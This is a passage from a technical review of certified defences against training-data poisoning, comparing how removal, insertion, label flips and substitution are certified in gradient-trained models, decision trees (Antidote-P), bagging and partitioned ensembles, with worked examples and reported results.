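Even exact limits allow combinations of parameters that no flip produces, but this had little effect here. Sosnin and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of all the retrained models and found that the area those boundaries cross was only slightly smaller than the area that the exact limits fail to certify.

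The factor of 22 probably does not carry over to the comparison of four kinds of change. One example made up 1/64 of a batch in the small experiment and 1/3,000 in the large one. The loss functions differ too. In a support vector machine, an example's gradient switches abruptly between zero and its full size, so if it is unclear which side of the margin the example is on, the whole gradient can be uncertain. In logistic regression, the gradient changes gradually. Sosnin and colleagues describe the interval method as extremely loose with so little data.

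The paper reports no such enumeration for removal or substitution, although it sets out exact optimisation problems for both. Removal would need only 128 more training runs. If these gave a real width of 5 and the interval method gave 110, the method would overstate the effect of removal by a factor of 22, the same as for label flips, and the order of the bounds would match the order of the real effects. If the real width were 15 and the interval width still 110, removal and flips would be about equally harmful, and the gap between their bounds would come from looseness in the bounds.

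Substitution is harder to check because the attacker can choose from infinitely many new examples. A search for harmful replacements would give a lower bound on the real width, and an exact program restricted to a bounded region of possible examples would give an upper bound.

The attacks in the 2024 paper are a weaker check. On the electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues shifted the features of 2,000 examples per batch by up to 0.02, in directions chosen to push particular parameters as far as possible. The parameters stayed close to their normal path, while the certified limits spread much further. A second attack replaced examples with copies of one target input carrying random labels, and its effect on the model's error also stayed within the certified limits. Both attacks choose their examples at random, so a stronger attacker might come closer to the limits, and loose limits may not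 explain the whole gap.

### Retinal scans

Feature perturbation and label flips rank in a different order on medical images. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to separate normal from abnormal scans in OCTMNIST, a collection of small retinal images. They first left out the rarest abnormal class, drusen (deposits under the retina). They then added the drusen scans, which an attacker might have altered, and retrained only the network's final dense layers. Each batch of 6,000 scans included 3,000 drusen scans.

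The researchers measured certified accuracy, the share of test scans whose predictions they could certify as correct. A natural threshold is the original network's accuracy before it was trained on any scans showing drusen. If certified accuracy falls below this threshold, the certificate no longer guarantees that training on the suspect scans was better than leaving them out.

| What the attacker can change | Changes per batch at which certified accuracy falls to the original network's |
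|---|---|
| Features, by slightly more than 0.02 | about 500 scans |
| Labels | 600 scans or more, or 20% of the drusen scans |

Five label flips were as damaging as 200 feature perturbations in the half-moons network, but here a feature perturbation is slightly more damaging than a flip. One reason may be that each scan has 784 pixels, and the attacker can shift all of them at once. In a linear model whose 784 weights had an average size of 0.05, shifting every pixel by 0.02 in the worst direction would move the score by 0.78. Much of the effect could also come from loose bounds, because the feature intervals pass through two convolutional layers before they reach the part of the network being trained. The initial training was designed to make the network resistant to pixel shifts, so an ordinary network might do worse.

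Certified accuracy fell faster when the attacker could change both features and labels. The 2024 paper describes this attacker as unbounded, which makes it a case of substitution. Both papers state that, in this setting, raising the clipping limit κ improved certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy. Neither paper explains the improvement, which is surprising because a larger κ widens the bounds at every step in the substitution formula.

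Sosnin and colleagues also tried a real attack on the labels, marking randomly chosen drusen scans as healthy and retraining. Accuracy dropped substantially but remained above the certified minimum. A random choice of scans is unlikely to be the worst one, so the true minimum lies between the certified minimum and the accuracy they measured.

A backdoor attacker, who can also alter the scan at test time, is much harder to certify against. Test-time shifts of 0.009 were enough to bring certified accuracy below 50%, even when all the training data were clean.

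### Settings that loosen the bounds

The half-moons comparison suits interval bounds unusually well because it has only ten parameters, ten steps and two classes, and each batch contains the whole dataset. On the electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues found that wider and deeper networks had looser bounds. A higher learning rate sped up learning but also loosened the bounds faster. Smaller batches and more passes through the data loosen them too.

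Some of these settings would also affect how the kinds of change compare. With three or more classes, the interval for a flipped label is especially loose. Removal does not use that interval, so its advantage over label flips would grow even if the model's real sensitivity to both stayed the same. Depth has a similar effect on feature perturbation, whose intervals pass through every layer and typically widen at each one. For label flips and feature perturbation, the claim that worst-case modifications bring extra over-approximation is therefore more plausible in a deep network with many classes than in the logistic regression that Sosnin and colleagues used to illustrate it.

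## Decision trees trained on missing, mislabelled or fake data

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a few yes-or-no tests to its features. Its training uses no gradients, so trees can help show whether removal is easier to certify in general or only under gradient descent. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents Antidote-P, a tool that certifies trees against inserted examples, flipped labels and removed examples. Antidote-P extends Antidote, which Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published in 2020 for training data that might contain planted examples. Label flips reduced the number of certified predictions the most, but removal had no clear advantage over insertion.

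### Training on many datasets at once

A tree learner starts with all the training examples and tries many questions, such as "Is the test score at most 3?" Each question divides the examples into two groups. A good question leaves mostly one label in each group. The learner measures how mixed the labels in a group are with Gini impurity, which for two classes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group with one of the labels. This is 0 when all the labels agree and 0.5 for an even mix. For each question, the learner multiplies each group's size by its impurity and adds the two results. It picks the question with the lowest total and can then divide each group again. The final groups are the leaves of the tree, and each leaf predicts its majority label.

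Meyer and colleagues give an example with nine job applicants. The employer rejected all four who scored 3 or less on a test and accepted four of the five who scored more. The low scorers have an impurity of 0 and the high scorers 0.32, so the split's impurity, weighted by group size, is 4 × 0 + 5 × 0.32 = 1.6. Suppose the employer may have wrongly rejected one Black applicant. Two of the rejected applicants are Black, so there are three possible datasets, the original and two with one rejection changed to an acceptance. Splitting at a score of 3 gives the lowest weighted impurity in all three, and the share of high scorers accepted is either 0.8 or 1. The tree therefore accepts a new applicant with a score of 7 in every case, and that prediction is certified stable.

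With larger datasets and budgets, Antidote-P uses intervals to cover all the possible datasets at once:

1. For each question, it finds the lowest and highest possible share of each label in both groups.
2. From these shares, it computes a lower and an upper limit on the question's cost.
3. It keeps every question that might be the cheapest, meaning that the question's lower limit is no higher than the smallest upper limit of any question.
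4. For each question it keeps, it finds the group that the new input falls into and lists the labels that could have the majority there.

If the combined list contains only one label, the prediction is certified stable. For deeper trees, the tool repeats these steps within each group.

### Why fake data means removal

Antidote-P has three basic perturbation models, each named after a possible flaw in the analyst's dataset D. In MISS, up to n examples may be missing, so the tool considers every dataset made by adding up to n arbitrary examples to D (insertion). In FLIP, up to n labels may be wrong (label perturbation). In FAKE, up to n examples may be fake, so the tool considers every dataset made by deleting up to n examples from D. FAKE is therefore a removal model, although the attack it guards against is an insertion.

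If a training set D contains fake examples, such as spam in scraped data, the clean dataset is D with those examples removed. Suppose five of the 1,000 reviews in D are planted. If an analyst proves that removing any five or fewer reviews leaves the prediction unchanged, then the analyst knows the prediction would be the same without the planted reviews, even without identifying them.

The certificate does not cover reviews planted later or genuine reviews whose labels the attacker changed. It also assumes the analyst has set n high enough, since a sixth fake review would put the clean dataset outside the guarantee.

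### Votes in a leaf

Suppose a leaf contains N training examples, c of which have the majority label. The table shows how far n changes can move the majority label's share when the leaf has at least n examples of each class.

| Kind of change | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (MISS) | c / (N + n) | (c + n) / (N + n) |
| Removal (FAKE) | (c − n) / (N − n) | c / (N − n) |
| Label flip (FLIP) | (c − n) / N | (c + n) / N |

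In a leaf of 100 examples with 60 in the majority, a budget of five gives these ranges:

| Kind of change | Range of the majority's share, n = 5 | Largest n that cannot overturn the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.571 to 0.619 | 19 |
| Removal | 0.579 to 0.632 | 19 |
| Label flip | 0.55 to 0.65 | 9 |

The majority leads by 20 votes, 60 to 40. Adding a minority example or deleting a majority example reduces the lead by one, so the majority still leads after 19 such changes and ties after 20. Flipping the label of a majority example reduces the lead by two, because the majority loses a vote and the minority gains one. The majority still leads 51 to 49 after nine flips and ties after ten.

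The same reasoning applies to any leaf. As long as the questions leading to it stay the same, its majority can withstand the same number of removals as insertions, and about half as many flips. Replacing an example does no more harm than flipping its label, since the worst replacement also takes one vote from the majority and gives one to the minority.

In gradient training, removing examples that the model fitted well did much less harm than inserting or relabelling examples, because well-fitted examples already had small gradients. In a decision tree's leaf, every example has one vote regardless of the model's confidence, so a good fit does not reduce the harm from removal.

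### Certification rates in 2021

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on four datasets:

- COMPAS, with 4,629 training examples, contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended.
- Adult Income has 32,561 examples and a label for high or low income.
- Drug Consumption has 1,262 examples about people's drug use.
- MNIST 1/7 has 13,007 black-and-white images of handwritten ones and sevens.

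The trees had depth one for COMPAS and Drug Consumption and depth two for the other datasets. The table shows the percentage of test predictions that the tool certified as stable. In the last column, insertions and removals each make up half the budget.

| Dataset and budget, as a share of the training set | Insertion | Label flips | Half insertion, half removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 0.1% | 81.9 | 71.5 | 76.2 |
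| COMPAS, 0.2% | 52.9 | 47.8 | 52.9 |
| Adult Income, 0.2% | 72.8 | 70.2 | 72.8 |
| Adult Income, 0.4% | 60.9 | 34.8 | 68.3 |
| Drug Consumption, 0.7% | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Drug Consumption, 1% | 85.1 | 7.1 | 85.1 |
| MNIST 1/7, 1% | 68 | 38 | 68 |

A tree of depth one has only two leaves, so a slightly larger budget can remove all of a leaf's certificates at once. The drop from 85.1% to 7.1% on Drug Consumption therefore does not show that flips are twelve times as harmful as insertions. Flips and insertions had the same rate at a budget of 0.7%.

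It is fairer to compare flips with twice as many insertions. On COMPAS, the tool certified 81.9% of predictions against flips of 0.05% of the labels, and the same percentage against insertions of 0.1%. On Adult Income, it certified 72.9% against flips of 0.1% and 72.8% against insertions of 0.2%. In every such pair that the paper reports, the rate for flips was at least as high as the rate for twice as many insertions, which fits the vote count. Meyer and colleagues similarly explain that a flip amounts to deleting an example and inserting it again with a different label.

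The paper has no results for removal alone, but its results for a mixture of removals and insertions provide indirect evidence. If removals were much easier to certify than insertions, replacing half the insertions with removals should raise the rate. On MNIST 1/7, the mixture and insertion alone had identical rates at all six budgets. On Adult Income the mixture did better at some budgets, by up to 8.7 percentage points, but on COMPAS it did up to 7.1 points worse. Some of these differences may come from rounding, because 0.05% of COMPAS is only about two examples. The results are consistent with removals and insertions being about equally hard to certify.

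The rate of predictions stable under 0.1% insertions combined with 0.1% removals is also a minimum rate for the removals alone, since any prediction stable under both is stable under either. It is a minimum for 0.1% substitutions too, because each substitution is one removal and one insertion. For COMPAS, the paper's text gives the combined rate as 50.5%, but its table gives 52.9%. The table lists 50.5% under insertions combined with flips, so the figure in the text is probably a copying error. Both figures are well below the 71.5% for 0.1% flips, as expected, since combining insertions and removals permits every flip and other changes.

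### Slack in choosing the question

Meyer and colleagues prove that the ranges for a label's share are as tight as possible for each basic kind of change, because some permitted dataset reaches each limit. The bounds become looser than necessary in the next step, when the tool computes a question's impurity score. Impurity depends on p × (1 − p), where p is a label's share, and interval arithmetic treats the two factors as if they could vary independently. It may combine a high p with a high 1 − p, although one falls when the other rises.

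For the group of 60 and 40 examples, five changes have the following effect on the group's part of the cost, which starts at 48:

| Kind of change | Actual range of the cost | Width | Range from interval arithmetic | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 48.0 to 51.4 | 3.4 | 43.5 to 55.7 | 12.2 |
| Removal | 44.2 to 48.0 | 3.8 | 40.5 to 53.2 | 12.7 |
| Label flip | 45.5 to 49.5 | 4.0 | 38.5 to 58.5 | 20.0 |

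Flips affect this impurity score barely more than removals do, but the tool's range for flips is 1.6 times as wide. With a wider range, the tool can rule out fewer questions as having the lowest score, and each remaining question might send the new input to a group with a different majority. Some of the disadvantage of flips may therefore come from the tool overestimating their effect. This problem is smaller in purer groups. In a group with 90 examples of one class and 10 of another, the score's actual range is 16.0 wide for five flips and 8.5 for five removals, while the tool's ranges are 20.0 and 11.0 wide.

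COMPAS is closer to the first case. Its best first question leaves an average impurity of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for Drug Consumption and 0.30 for Adult Income. Meyer and colleagues attribute the low rates on COMPAS to this poor separation between the classes, which makes the tree itself less stable. Poor separation also loosens the interval ranges, so both effects could contribute to the low rates.

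The researchers looked for real instability by trying 10,000 random sets of label flips on COMPAS and checking whether any of 100 test predictions changed. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, or about 23 examples, changed four predictions. The tool certified 9.3% as stable at this budget, so 86.7% were neither changed nor certified. At 3%, random flips changed 32 predictions and the tool certified none. Random flips are a weak attack because they rarely concentrate on the leaf that determines a prediction. Attacks designed for trees, such as those in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024), would be a better test.

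Deeper trees were much harder to certify. With 0.1% of labels flipped, the certification rate on Drug Consumption fell from 94.5% at depth one to 83.8% at depth two and 8.5% at depth three. Meyer and colleagues explain that if the first question divides the data in half, all the flips could fall in one half, where they make up 0.2% of the examples. This is a real vulnerability, because an attacker who wants to change one prediction can put every flip in the half that determines it. But the tool also overstates what an attacker can do by allowing the full budget again after each question. An attacker may need several flips to change the first question, and the tool does not subtract them from the number available further down. This resembles the slack in gradient training that comes from allowing n altered examples in every batch.

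Keeping track of all the possible questions also takes time and memory. On Adult Income, certifying one prediction took 0.6 seconds with 0.1% of labels flipped, but 5,200 seconds and 60 gigabytes of memory with 0.6% flipped.

### Errors that affect one group

Analysts often suspect a particular kind of error, so Antidote-P allows targeted perturbation models, which limit the changes to examples that meet a condition. The condition can involve both features and labels, such as "women with a negative label".

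Targeting helps most when the suspected errors are all in the same direction. In the leaf with 60 positive and 40 negative examples, five flips in either direction give a positive share between 0.55 and 0.65. If only negative labels may be wrong, the range is 0.60 to 0.65, and no number of flips can remove the leaf's positive majority. On Adult Income, limiting the flips to women with negative labels raised the certification rate from 34.8% to 71.0% at a budget of 0.4%.

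The rates also differed between demographic groups. With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels flipped, the tool certified 50.4% of predictions for White women, 38.8% for White men and none for Black people. The random flips suggest that at least part of this difference is real, and not just an effect of loose bounds. Flipping 3% of the labels at random changed the predictions for 50% of Black women and 37% of Black men, compared with 29% of White women and 27% of White men.

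The gap depended on the type of error assumed. When Meyer and colleagues assumed that over-policing had given some Black people wrong positive labels, the tool could certify 32.9% of predictions for White people and none for Black people at budgets of 1.1% and above. When they instead assumed that under-policing had given some White people wrong negative labels, the gap almost disappeared, and Black men had the highest certification rate. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) studied linear models with label errors and also found that the assumed type of error determined which predictions were affected and whether demographic groups fared differently. Its analysis was exact, so loose bounds cannot explain that result.

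### Later work on trees

The original Antidote certifies predictions against the removal of training examples, but its guarantees also weaken quickly in deeper trees. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) reports that at depth four, a budget of four examples often reduced Antidote's accuracy guarantee to zero.

PrivaTree chooses a tree's questions and leaf labels partly at random, which limits the influence of any single example. It guarantees the tree's average accuracy instead of individual predictions. At the stricter of the two privacy settings tested, each added or removed example lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 1% of its value. On a dataset of telescope readings, this tree was 58.5% accurate, with a guaranteed accuracy of 52.9% if an attacker changed 0.1% of the training set and 20.1% if the attacker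 changed 1%. Guessing between two equally common classes would score 50%, so only the first guarantee is better than chance, and only slightly. The formula treats additions and removals identically, so it can't be used to tell which is more harmful.

Research on deletion requests has produced trees designed to handle removal in particular. *Machine Unlearning* (2023), a survey, describes HedgeCut, a system by Schelter and colleagues that labels a question as robust if deleting a small number of examples would not change the structure of the tree below it. After a deletion, HedgeCut keeps these parts of the tree and updates only the counts in the leaves. For the other questions, it stores alternative subtrees and switches to one if necessary. *FUTURE* (2025), a paper on deleting data from groups of trees, says this approach makes fast deletion possible.

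If every question on an input's path is provably robust to n removals, and the majority in its leaf leads by more than n votes, no n removals can change the tree's prediction. The second condition is needed because removals can change the majority in the leaf even when the questions stay the same. Such a certificate would avoid the loose cost ranges in Antidote-P, but it would cover only removal.

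Brophy and Lowd (2021), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, designed random forests that can delete a training example orders of magnitude faster than retraining, with little or no loss of accuracy. Fast deletion also reduces the computation needed to test the removal of each example in turn.

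## Bagging: separate formulas for deletion, insertion and modification

A random forest trains many trees, each on its own random sample of the data, and combines their answers. This technique, called bagging, works with any learning algorithm, including neural networks. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves that a large enough majority among the models certifies a prediction, and derives separate certified radii for deletion, insertion and modification. Deletion has the largest radius, as it does in gradient training. None of that advantage comes from loose bounds if the certificate has to hold for every possible learning algorithm.

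### Counting subsamples

In the formulas for bagging, n is the number of training examples and r is the number of altered examples. Jia and colleagues call removal "deletion" and substitution "modification".

Each model trains on a subsample of k examples, drawn at random with replacement from the n training examples, so there are nᵏ equally likely subsamples. For a given input, the ensemble predicts the most popular label among the models. The share of subsamples whose models predict that label is p₁, the share for the runner-up is p₂, and the gap between these shares is Δ = p₁ − p₂.

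Suppose the dataset contains only the examples a, b and c, and k is 2. There are nine possible subsamples: aa, ab, ac, ba, bb, bc, ca, cb and cc. Removing c leaves four of them: aa, ab, ba and bb. Replacing c with a new example d gives nine subsamples, five of which contain d. Adding d to the original three examples gives 16 subsamples, seven of which contain d. The original vote includes the subsamples without d, but it doesn't show how models trained on the others would vote.

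The chance that a subsample contains at least one of r particular examples is

q = 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ

Removing those examples eliminates a share q of the subsamples and creates no new ones. In the worst case, all the lost votes were for the leading label. Its votes fall from p₁ to p₁ − q, while the runner-up keeps p₂, so the leader still wins if q < Δ.

Modification removes the same share of subsamples as deletion and adds equally many new ones. In the worst case, the leader loses q and the runner-up gains q, so the leader wins only if 2q < Δ.

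Insertion eliminates no subsamples, but the old ones make up only a share s = (n/(n + r))ᵏ of the new total. They give the leader an advantage of sΔ, and the runner-up could win all the votes from the new subsamples, a share of 1 − s. The leader still wins if 1 − s < sΔ, or equivalently (1 + r/n)ᵏ − 1 < Δ.

| Kind of change | Condition for a certificate | Solved for r |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ < Δ | r < n × (1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/k)) |
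| Insertion | (1 + r/n)ᵏ − 1 < Δ | r < n × ((1 + Δ)^(1/k) − 1) |
| Substitution | 2 × (1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ) < Δ | r < n × (1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/k)) |

The last column matches the three corollaries that Jia and colleagues derive, except that theirs also subtract two negligible rounding terms from Δ. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped those terms. Their general theorem leads to conditions of the same form when models draw examples without replacement, or include each example independently with a fixed probability. (Their special case for removal gives new subsamples a total probability of 1, apparently a misprint for 0.)

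The substitution formula also applies to feature and label perturbation. A subsample with one flipped label or one slightly brighter pixel is a new subsample, and the certificate assumes nothing about how a model trained on it would vote. Bagging certificates therefore have the same radius for small changes to examples as for arbitrary replacements.

### How far removal pulls ahead

The table gives the certified radius for a dataset of 60,000 examples, the size of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with subsamples of 100.

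| Gap Δ | Removal | Insertion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 133 | 109 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 414 | 243 | 172 |
| 0.8 | 957 | 353 | 305 |
| 0.99 | 2,700 | 414 | 408 |
| 1 | 59,999 | 417 | 414 |

When the vote is close, removal and insertion have almost the same radius, about twice the radius for substitution. The votes in a decision tree's leaf followed the same pattern. As the vote gap widens, the radius for removal grows much faster than the other two.

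The last row, where Δ = 1, shows why. Models trained on every possible subsample predict the same label. Any subsample of the data left after a removal was also possible before it, so the original vote already includes its model, and the prediction stays the same even if only one example is left. With 415 substitutions, however, more than half of all subsamples contain new data. If the models trained on them all predicted another label, the ensemble's prediction would change, even though the original vote was unanimous.

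Removal's tight bounds in gradient training had a similar explanation, but slack in the bounds could account for part of the advantage in that setting. For bagging, a tightness theorem makes it possible to check whether it does.

### Whether the formulas can be improved

Jia and colleagues prove that, for an attacker who can mix removals, insertions and substitutions, no certificate that relies only on the votes can have a larger radius than theirs. If r exceeds their certified radius, there is a learning algorithm with the observed vote shares, and an altered dataset with r changes, for which the original label loses or ties. The theorem ignores the rounding terms and assumes that the estimated vote shares are compatible with a total of 1.

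The theorem has no separate statement for removal alone. When different types of change can be mixed, the worst case within the certified range uses only substitutions, so the theorem's counterexample need not be a pure removal. But the construction in its proof also works for removal.

Suppose 90% of the subsamples vote "seven" and 10% vote "one", so Δ = 0.8 and the certified radius for removal is 957. For any 958 training examples, slightly more than 80% of the subsamples contain at least one of them. A learning algorithm could predict "seven" on all of those subsamples and on enough others to make 90%, and "one" on the rest. After the 958 examples are removed, slightly less than 10% of the original subsamples still vote "seven", while the full 10% still vote "one". The prediction changes, so 957 is the best possible radius.

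A similar construction works for insertion, in which every new subsample votes for the runner-up. So when the learning algorithm is unknown, the whole difference between 957 removals and 305 substitutions is real.

*Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) independently supports the result for removing a single example. It shows that when model outputs lie between 0 and 1, removing one example can shift the ensemble's average output by at most the chance that a subsample contains that example. The shift reaches this limit for a model that memorises its data, outputting 1 if the test input is in its subsample and 0 otherwise.

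Soloff and colleagues also proved that most single removals shift the prediction by much less than the maximum. With 60,000 examples and subsamples of 100, the largest possible shift is about 0.0017, and their bound implies that at most about 1% of the examples can cause a shift at least half that large. Removing a carefully chosen group can still change the prediction. In the construction with 958 examples, removing any one of them lowers the share for "seven" by less than 0.0002, but removing them all reverses the prediction.

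Real learning algorithms are less erratic than the one in that construction. A neural network may well give the same answer when one label in its subsample is wrong, but the substitution formula treats its vote as lost. EnsembleCert, the method in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), avoids this by using information about the individual models. For ensembles of very wide networks trained on separate parts of the data, it gives significantly tighter certificates against label flips. So when the learning algorithm is known, some of the apparent harm from flips comes from the looseness of the bound. Similar information might also increase the radius for removal, so the result does not show which change would be easier to certify.

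### Estimating the vote

With n = 60,000 and k = 100, there are about 10⁴⁷⁸ possible subsamples, far too many to train a model on each. Jia and colleagues instead train 1,000 models on random subsamples and count their votes. They compute a lower limit on p₁ and an upper limit on p₂ from these counts, and use the difference in place of Δ.

They set the limits so that, with at least 99.9% confidence, every certificate for the 10,000 test images is correct. The interval methods for gradient training and decision trees have no such chance of error. The guarantee applies to the vote over all possible subsamples, so if someone altered the data and trained another 1,000 models, a close vote could still go the other way by chance.

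Estimation also limits how far the radius for removal can exceed the radius for substitution. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the lower limit on p₁ is about 0.982, so the estimated gap cannot exceed about 0.964. At that gap, the radius is roughly 1,950 for removal and 390 for substitution. A gap of 0.99 would require about 3,700 models that all agreed.

In 2020, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of MNIST test predictions as correct when an attacker could arbitrarily modify, delete or insert 100 training examples. At that budget, the formula for modification requires a gap of more than 0.307, compared with 0.154 for deletion alone. On the easier task of distinguishing ones from sevens, they certified 96.95% of predictions at a budget of 50, while the earlier methods they tested certified none.

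They also compared the kinds of change on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Certified accuracy was highest for removal. It was lowest for substitution and mixed attacks, whose curves coincided, as expected if the worst mixed attack consists entirely of substitutions.

Smaller subsamples increase all three radii, because each altered example affects fewer models. If k falls from 100 to 30 and the gap stays at 0.8, the radius for removal rises from 957 to about 3,130, and the radius for substitution rises from 305 to about 1,010. But each model then trains on less data, which lowers accuracy and can narrow the gap. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by starting with a network pretrained on other images, which they assumed no attacker had altered.

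Later methods improved on the 2020 results. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) combined random sampling with the noise used in differential privacy and reported guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones. *Run-Off Election* (2023) reported the best results to date for individual predictions against an attacker who can insert, delete or modify images. *BagFlip* extended certification to backdoor attacks.

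### One altered dataset, many predictions

A separate radius for each prediction allows for an attacker who chooses a different altered dataset for every test input. In practice, the attacker must use one altered dataset for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) used this constraint in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* to bound how many predictions can change at once.

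One of their examples has three models and three test inputs, and the attacker can control any one model. The attacker can reverse any single prediction by controlling the right model, so none is certified individually. But no choice of model reverses all three, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least one prediction stays the same, without specifying which.

For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues look for the worst attack with an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no decisions. On a bank marketing dataset with 10,000 test cases and 20 models, individual certificates gave an upper limit of 401 predictions that one removal or insertion could change. The collective certificate lowered this limit to 282.

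Solving the program exactly can take too long. On CIFAR-10, with 50 models and a budget equal to 5% of that number, individual certificates covered 8,221 of 10,000 predictions. The collective method covered 8,393 before it ran out of time. Dividing the test set into smaller groups and solving each separately raised the number to 8,694. This division loses some precision because the worst attack may differ between groups, but the solver gets much closer to the exact answer for each group.

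These certificates apply to a fixed set of trained models, so they need no confidence limits. That helps most when there are few models. With 40 ordinary bagged models on the bank data and the same 5% budget, the 2020 method certified 1,509 predictions. Individual certificates without confidence limits covered 5,250, and the collective certificate covered 5,385.

Ordinary bagging certifies poorly when there are few models, because some examples appear in several subsamples by chance. With 20 models on the bank data, no certificates remained at a budget of two. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed hash bagging, which uses a fixed rule to assign examples to models. In its simplest form, each example goes to exactly one model. A removal or an insertion affects one model, and a substitution can affect two, because the old and new examples may belong to different models. At a budget of two,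 individual certificates for hash bagging still covered 9,009 of the 10,000 predictions.

Removal loses its advantage over insertion under this rule. In random bagging, every subsample that is still possible after a removal was already counted in the original vote. But in hash bagging, the model that used the removed example is retrained on a smaller set that was not part of the original vote, so the certificate has to treat the model's new vote as unknown.

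## Partitioned ensembles and the cost of one edit

Hash bagging in its simplest form works like the earlier method in Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation*. A fixed rule divides the training data into separate parts, one for each model, so removal and insertion again have the same certified radius. The radius for label flips can be half as large, equally large or, in a variant designed for flips, dozens of times larger.

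### One part, one vote

The rule is a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same number for the same example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose a part. With 100 parts, an image whose pixels sum to 30,512 goes to part 12. The hash depends only on the example, so adding, deleting or reordering other examples never moves that example to a different part.

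Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each part before training and fix the random seed, so the certificate still applies if a company deletes a record, reshuffles the rest and retrains. Interval certificates for gradient training do not cover that case.

Each insertion or deletion changes one part, so at most one model can change its vote. The certificate assumes nothing about how that model will vote after retraining. In the worst case, its vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leader has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the certified radius is

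(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest value that this formula gives for any rival. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give ties to the lower number.

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "seven" over "one". After 19 votes change sides, "seven" still leads 51 to 49. A 20th change produces a tie, which goes to "one" because it has the lower class number, so the certified radius is 19. If "one" had led 70 to 30, the tie would have preserved the prediction and the radius would be 20.

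Even a unanimous vote has a radius of at most half the number of models, which is 50 here. In random bagging, by contrast, a unanimous vote over all possible subsamples could withstand the removal of all but one example.

### The price of each change

Levine and Feizi measure the budget by the symmetric difference, the number of examples that appear in only one of two datasets. An insertion or a deletion counts as one edit. A substitution counts as two and can affect two parts, as in hash bagging. A radius of 20 therefore covers 20 deletions, 10 substitutions, or 12 deletions and 8 insertions.

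The table applies this to the 70-to-30 vote with a radius of 20.

| Kind of change | Parts that one change can affect | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1 | 20 |
| Insertion | 1 | 20 |
| Label flip, if the hash ignores labels | 1 | 20 |
| Label flip, if the hash uses labels | 2 | 10 |
| Feature perturbation | 2 | 10 |
| Substitution | 2 | 10 |

The sum of an example's pixel values determines its part and doesn't depend on its label, so flipping the label leaves the example in the same part and affects only one vote. But in random bagging and in a decision tree's leaf, a flip could do about twice as much damage as a deletion when the vote is close.

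An imperceptible change to an image is harder to certify than its deletion, because brightening one pixel by a single step raises the pixel sum by one and moves the image to the next part. In gradient training, by contrast, small feature changes were the easiest to certify.

A different hash would change this ranking. If the hash used only a record number that attackers could not alter, a replacement would stay in the same part as the original. A single change of any of the five kinds would then affect one part, and all five kinds would have the same radius.

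### Why deletion gains nothing

As in hash bagging, the certificate counts a model's vote as lost when an example is removed from its training data, just as it does when one is inserted.

This caution is necessary when the learning algorithm is unknown. An algorithm could produce a model that votes "seven" when a particular example is present and "one" when it is missing. If 21 of the 70 models behaved this way, 21 deletions would reverse the prediction. The equal radii for removal and insertion therefore do not come from a loose bound.

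If the training algorithm is known, deletions are easier to check than other changes. Splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into 3,000 parts leaves about 20 images in each. Retraining on each part with each of its images removed in turn would take 60,000 runs, or about 270 hours at the 0.27 minutes per model that Levine and Feizi report. If no single deletion changes a part's vote, an attacker needs at least two deletions to change it, and the certified radius may increase. Checking single label flips would take nine times as many runs, because each image has nine possible wrong labels. Checking every possible inserted image would be infeasible.

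### When only the labels can change

Using more parts raises the maximum radius but leaves each model with less training data. For attacks that change only labels, Levine and Feizi reduce this problem with a semi-supervised variant, in which each model learns from all the images but only its own part's labels.

An algorithm first learns visual features once from the unlabelled images, for example by predicting how an image has been rotated. Each model then learns to classify those shared features from the labels in its part. Because flipping labels leaves the images unchanged, Levine and Feizi can sort the images and distribute them evenly, without a hash. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, the even distribution raised the median certified radius from 606 label flips to 645.

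The next table compares the original method with this variant. The median radius is the largest budget at which at least half of all test images have predictions certified as correct.

| Dataset and number of parts | Average accuracy of one model, original method | Median radius, insertions and deletions | Average accuracy of one model, label variant | Median radius, label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
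| MNIST, 1,200 | 77.0% | 448 | 80.8% | 485 |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 49.5% | 509 | 57.7% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 56.4% | 9 | 89.1% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 35.2% | 5 | 86.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 23.2% | none | 75.8% | 392 |

On CIFAR-10, the original method got worse as the number of parts grew. With 1,000 parts, the ensemble's ordinary accuracy was 44.5%, so it could not certify half the test images as correct at any budget. The label variant instead improved, certifying half the test images as correct against up to 392 label flips, with an ordinary accuracy of 89.0%.

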